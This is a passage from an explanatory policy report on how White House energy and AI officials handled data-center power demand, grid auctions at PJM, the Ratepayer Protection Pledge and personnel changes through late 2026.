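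### The dispute over wind and solar

The main objection to the officials' shared message was that discouraging wind and solar made little sense if the country needed power within two years. Trump had signed a tax law on July 4 that cut incentives for renewable energy, and critics said the cuts would hold back data centers (Marshall, 2025, *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid*). Solar was the fastest-growing source of US power at the time. Lisa Gilbert, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the AI Action Plan a "fossil fuel subsidy in disguise".

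One of the hosts raised the objection with Wright on stage on July 23, asking why he was "so down on solar". The host said that solar was the cheapest thing to install and that batteries made it reliable. Wright replied that all the batteries in the country could store only five minutes of its electricity. In Texas, he said, wind and solar made up 35% of generating capacity but delivered 8% of the power when demand peaked in winter cold spells. The host objected that this was two weeks of the year. "But those are the two weeks that matter," said Wright, noting that more than 200 people had died in the Texas winter storm of 2021.

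Wright was right that a grid has to survive its worst hours. A solar farm produces nothing on a freezing night, so a data center that runs around the clock needs another source then. Other plants should therefore stay available, but this is no reason to build less solar, because the same farm lets gas plants burn less fuel on sunny days. The five-minute figure for batteries is also less damning than it sounds, since nobody expects them to run the whole country alone, only to cover the gap when other sources fall short.

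Wright added that he was "pro solar" but did not want taxpayers to pay for it. Agen made the same argument in September. He said that renewables had received "unfair preferential treatment" and that the country needed baseload power, from plants that run steadily. Energy sources that still could not survive without tax subsidies, he said, were "not going to survive".

At CSIS, Brian Dabbs of E&E News pointed out that nuclear power also depended on tax breaks and federal loans. Agen replied that nuclear was new, had lacked investment, would be reliable and could use more American materials. The start-ups' designs are new, but the industry has sold electricity since the 1950s. Wright argued more persuasively in July that because the government had "smothered the industry" for three decades, even a believer in free markets could support some temporary help.

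Jennifer Dlouhy of Bloomberg asked Agen how his statement that investors wanted certainty fit with stopping work on offshore wind farms that already had all their permits. He answered that certainty was for projects that did not rely on tax money, which addressed subsidies but not the halting of construction. Ari Natter, also of Bloomberg, then asked about a wind farm by the Danish company Orsted that the administration had stopped when it was 80% complete. Agen would not discuss it because of a lawsuit, but said that Interior was reviewing whether officials under President Joe Biden had rushed the permits for wind projects.

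In April, Burgum told the Hill & Valley Forum that the energy council was working on insurance to protect investors in fossil fuels and mining from the US government. If a future president wiped out such a project by executive order, he said, "they've got to write you a check".

Independent analysts support the critics on how much power AI will need. BloombergNEF, a research firm, projected that data centers would use 8.6% of US electricity by 2035, up from 3.5%. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated their demand could triple by 2028. These figures don't measure how much supply the tax changes would remove, and the critics in Marshall's report gave no estimate. At CSIS, Majkut put the critics' case to Agen, but Majkut also thought pipelines and transmission lines were the biggest obstacles to abundant energy. More solar farms would not fix that, since they need transmission lines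 too.

On balance, the critics had the stronger argument about the next few years, given the officials' own timetable. Wright and Burgum said nuclear would come later, and Burgum admitted to shortages in the gas power supply chain. That left solar as one of the few sources companies could add quickly.

The AI officials had good reason to care about this because the companies they wanted to help needed power soon. Yet the plan that Kratsios and Sacks signed called for the government to connect dispatchable plants first, and the new technologies it recommended were geothermal and nuclear. Those pages matched Burgum and Wright's position, whether or not anyone from the energy council helped write them.

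## What happened when power bills became an issue and Sacks left?

In November 2025, the Energy Department and the AI officials got their first formal joint project, which was about using AI for science rather than supplying power for AI. Household electricity bills soon became the bigger political problem, and the energy council took the lead on them.

### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to build a shared computing platform where scientists can train AI models on government data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14363, gives roles to three of the four main officials:

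- **Wright**, as Energy Secretary, carries out the mission and runs the platform, using his department's national laboratories.
- **Kratsios** provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body for research policy.
- **Sacks** has one task. Wright must coordinate with him and Kratsios when setting up partnerships with outside companies and universities.

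The order also gave Wright 60 days, until January 23, 2026, to send Kratsios a list of at least 20 scientific challenges. Kratsios then had 30 days to review it and work with other agencies on a longer one. Wright had until August 21 to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. He must also report to Trump every year through Kratsios and the budget director, with the first report due by November 24, 2026. This is a much stronger link than the coal report of April 2025, which Kratsios and Sacks received but did not have to act on.

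The mission ties Wright's department to OSTP, but the order does not name the energy council. The order includes "energy dominance" among its aims and nuclear fission and fusion among its research subjects, but it gives Burgum and the Interior Department no role.

It also led to a White House meeting before the end of 2025, where Wright, Kratsios and Darío Gil, the mission's director, met companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. This is better evidence of working contact between Wright and Kratsios than the July launch, where they spoke in separate sessions. But the meeting was about research partnerships, and Wright attended as Energy Secretary.

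### The appeal to PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the country's largest power grid, which serves more than 67 million people in 13 states, according to CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill*. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. Electricity suppliers pay for those promises and pass the cost on to their customers.

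The cost had risen more than sevenfold over three annual auctions, according to the Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026). In the latest auction, PJM had failed for the first time to buy as much capacity as it needed. The department blamed plant closures under Biden. E&E News' *White House, states plunge into power market politics* attributed the rising prices to the rush to build data centers. Both explanations can be true, since closures reduce supply and data centers increase demand.

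On January 15, 2026, Burgum, Wright and the governors of all 13 states signed a Statement of Principles, as National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* recorded. They presented it at the White House the next day. They asked PJM to:

- hold an emergency auction by September 2026 for new power plants, and guarantee the winners' prices for 15 years
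- charge the cost to suppliers that serve new data centers
- keep an existing limit on capacity prices for two more annual auctions
- count a planned data center in its forecasts only if the developer has made a real financial commitment

The grid reliability agreement was the council's own act. The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) credits the council in its title, and the law blog Gravel2Gavel lists it as a signatory. *Governor Stein Advocates for Lower Electricity Costs* (2026), from the North Carolina Governor's Office, names both the Energy Department and the council as signatories, but Governor Josh Stein thanked only the department.

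Neither department named Kratsios, Sacks or OSTP in its announcement, although both justified the plan partly by the needs of AI. The three may have helped behind the scenes, but energy officials led the most important public White House action on data center power that winter.

The statement was not binding, and the council and the governors had no power to make PJM act on it. PJM's market rules let it seek an emergency auction only after three shortfalls in a row, and it had had one. The council and the governors were therefore asking PJM to change its rules, which requires approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

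PJM's board published its own decision on January 16. *US Data Center Demand* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares it with the statement. The board agreed to speed up an emergency purchase of capacity but wanted to discuss the design first, while the governors and the council thought PJM had consulted enough. The board did not commit to extending the price limit and worried that a limit could hide the high prices that encourage investors to build. That worry is reasonable, though a 15-year guarantee would give investors in new plants another reason to build.

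PJM later proposed a purchase, which Gravel2Gavel's *PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* treated as a follow-up to the January statement. The council can claim only part of the credit, because PJM was already working on rules for data centers when Burgum and Wright stepped in.

### Who would pay

Interior announced that "a coalition of leading technology companies" had "committed to funding this new generation capacity", but it named none of them, and the signatories were all public officials. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), published the same day, said only that officials were urging PJM to make data centers pay. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026) described a plan to compel the companies. Interior seems to have overstated their commitment, since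 there would be little need to compel companies that had already agreed.

Suppose a company connects a new 300-megawatt data center in Ohio. The money would move in three steps.

1. PJM holds the auction and guarantees the new plants a price for 15 years.
2. PJM bills the electricity suppliers that serve new data centers. A data center escapes the charge if it has bought its own new capacity or has agreed to cut its use when the grid is short. Any cost left over goes to suppliers that still lack enough capacity.
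3. The supplier recovers the money from its customers, under rules that the state sets.

The third step determines what households pay. Suppose the supplier's bill for this data center is $50 million a year (an invented figure) and the supplier has a million household customers. The state's utility commission could let the supplier spread the cost evenly over those households, at $50 a year each, or assign it all to the data center, in which case the households would pay none of it.

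Neither PJM nor the energy council controls that choice. The governors promised to use their powers to make the commissions charge data centers, but a governor usually cannot dictate a commission's rates. On May 20, four months after the governors made that promise, PJM's board sent them a letter quoting it as a reminder (PJM 2026).

The Energy Department also wanted data centers to pay for the new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not". Companies often plan more data centers than they build. If PJM bought 15 years of capacity for a project that its developer then canceled, somebody else would have to cover the cost. It is hard to bill a company that never builds its data center, which is one reason for counting only developers that have signed a contract or put up collateral.

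### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House (Stanciuc, 2026, *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities*). They agreed to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need, including any capacity they reserve but do not use.

The pledge is voluntary. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the pledge itself gives households no way to enforce it. A utility contract or a state rule on the same terms would bind the company.

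It is unclear which White House office negotiated the pledge. Officials credited Trump personally. The promise to pay for unused capacity matches what the Energy Department had asked for in January, so the energy council may have been involved. The match is weak evidence, since anyone worried about canceled data centers would want the same clause.

Kratsios soon used the pledge to defend AI in general. At an Axios event on March 25, an interviewer asked him about voters' fears over jobs, child safety and AI's effect on daily life. He kept returning to the pledge, according to Axios' *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills*, and said the companies had in effect agreed to "build, bring or buy their own power" for every data center.

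This answered concerns about electricity bills reasonably well, but it didn't address parents' worries about chatbots or workers' worries about layoffs. In July 2025, the president's science adviser had talked about permits and electricians. Now he was promoting a promise about electricity costs, which OSTP has no power to regulate.

On July 23, exactly a year after the launch of the AI Action Plan, the White House held a second signing. Merino (2026) reported nearly 200 new signatories in *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*, while Pineda (2026) reported more than 200 in *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs*. The White House had planned to invite utilities, governors and the companies that build and run data centers for the big technology firms. One official said the first pledge had been "so impactful" that others wanted to join. Stanciuc's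 explanation was that the first pledge had covered the wrong companies, because technology firms do not set household electricity rates.

Stanciuc's explanation is more convincing. Utilities propose rates and state commissions approve them, so adding utilities brought the pledge closer to the people who set them. The groups Stanciuc listed did not include the commissions.

The pledge could help hold bills down, because a company that pays for its own substation leaves less for its neighbors to pay. But data centers and households buy power in the same regional market. If a data center starts drawing electricity two years before its promised gas plant is running, it pushes up prices for everyone in the meantime, even if the company eventually pays for the whole plant. Such delays are likely, given the turbine shortage Burgum described in 2025.

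It is also too early to look for an effect on household bills, since power plants take years to build. Axios said in another headline that the pledge "may be more bark than bite" but still mattered. That seems about right, because a regulator can now quote a company's promise back to it when the company asks for a cheaper rate.

### Sacks and Krishnan leave

On March 26, the day after Kratsios spoke at the Axios event, Sacks announced that he was leaving as AI czar. He told Bloomberg Television that he had used up his time as a special government employee. Nandita Bose of Reuters noted that Sacks had called earlier that month for the US to "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, a rare break with the administration's line. Bose did not present this as the reason for his exit.

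Sacks gave up one of his two posts but stayed on as co-chair of PCAST with Kratsios. Trump had announced in December 2024 that Sacks would lead the panel, though several reports treated the job as new. Sacks said the panel would let him advise on a wider range of technology, and that he would keep helping with the AI framework the White House had just sent to Congress.

The panel had been short of members until the day before, when the White House published *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The first 13 of an eventual 24 members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council*. Meta, Oracle and Google had all signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge that month.

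So Sacks still had access to the president through PCAST, where he now sat with some of the largest buyers of electricity in the country. But PCAST only gives advice. Mitchell reported that the White House said the council would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, and did not mention power supply in describing that focus.

Sriram Krishnan, Sacks's fellow AI adviser, was the next to go, announcing on June 6 that he would leave at the end of the month. Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) gave no reason and named no successor.

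The White House does not seem to have said who would take over dealings with the energy officials after Sacks left. Kratsios is the most likely person. He had a seat on the energy council, shared the Genesis Mission with Wright and was speaking for the pledge. But all of this began before Sacks left, so it does not show that Kratsios took over any of Sacks's work.

Peter Lake, the energy council's electricity specialist, left in July. He was the third to leave in just over four months, after Sacks and Sacks's best-known colleague. If the council and the White House AI team had worked together mainly through these three people, their successors would have had to rebuild that relationship.

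### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump filled part of the gap on October 4, 2026, with a task force on AI. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, since he was trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) listed three other officials:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
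- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office

The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

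Kratsios, Burgum and Wright are missing from these lists, which may be incomplete, and the reports describe no formal tie to OSTP or the energy council. As listed, the membership reverses that of the energy council, where Kratsios has a seat and Sacks never did. The defense and Treasury secretaries belong to both bodies. Both bodies answer to the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so she is the most obvious person to settle a dispute between them.

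The task force is formally weaker than the energy council. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget and no authority in law, and that Trump announced it in a social media post. The council has an executive order that directs agencies to cooperate with it.

The two bodies also have different subjects. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that, by October 19, Clayton's group was looking at how to use existing law to make AI companies act responsibly. Days before he announced the task force, Trump had persuaded Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk to sign a one-page safety accord with no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but declined to sign. Both had signed the electricity pledge in March, so they were apparently more willing to make promises about power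 bills than about safety.

The task force is most likely to overlap with Agen's team when it follows its instruction to consult "critical infrastructure providers", which would normally include electric utilities. Clayton could end up asking utilities about AI while Agen's team asks the same companies about power plants.

*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) and *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) both call Clayton the "AI czar", the informal title Sacks had held. It is unclear whether Clayton also took over the formal post of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. This matters in practice because the Genesis Mission order still directs Wright to coordinate with whoever holds that post.

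### The posts in December 2026

Going by reports up to October, these people held the main posts in early December:

| Post | Holder |
|---|---|
| Chair of the energy council | Doug Burgum |
| Vice chair of the energy council | Chris Wright |
| Executive director of the energy council | Jarrod Agen, still in charge in August |
| Senior director for power at the energy council | Unclear since Peter Lake left in July |
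| Director of OSTP | Michael Kratsios |
| Special Advisor for AI and Crypto | Unclear since David Sacks left in March |
| Co-chairs of PCAST | Michael Kratsios and David Sacks |
| Head of the Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton |
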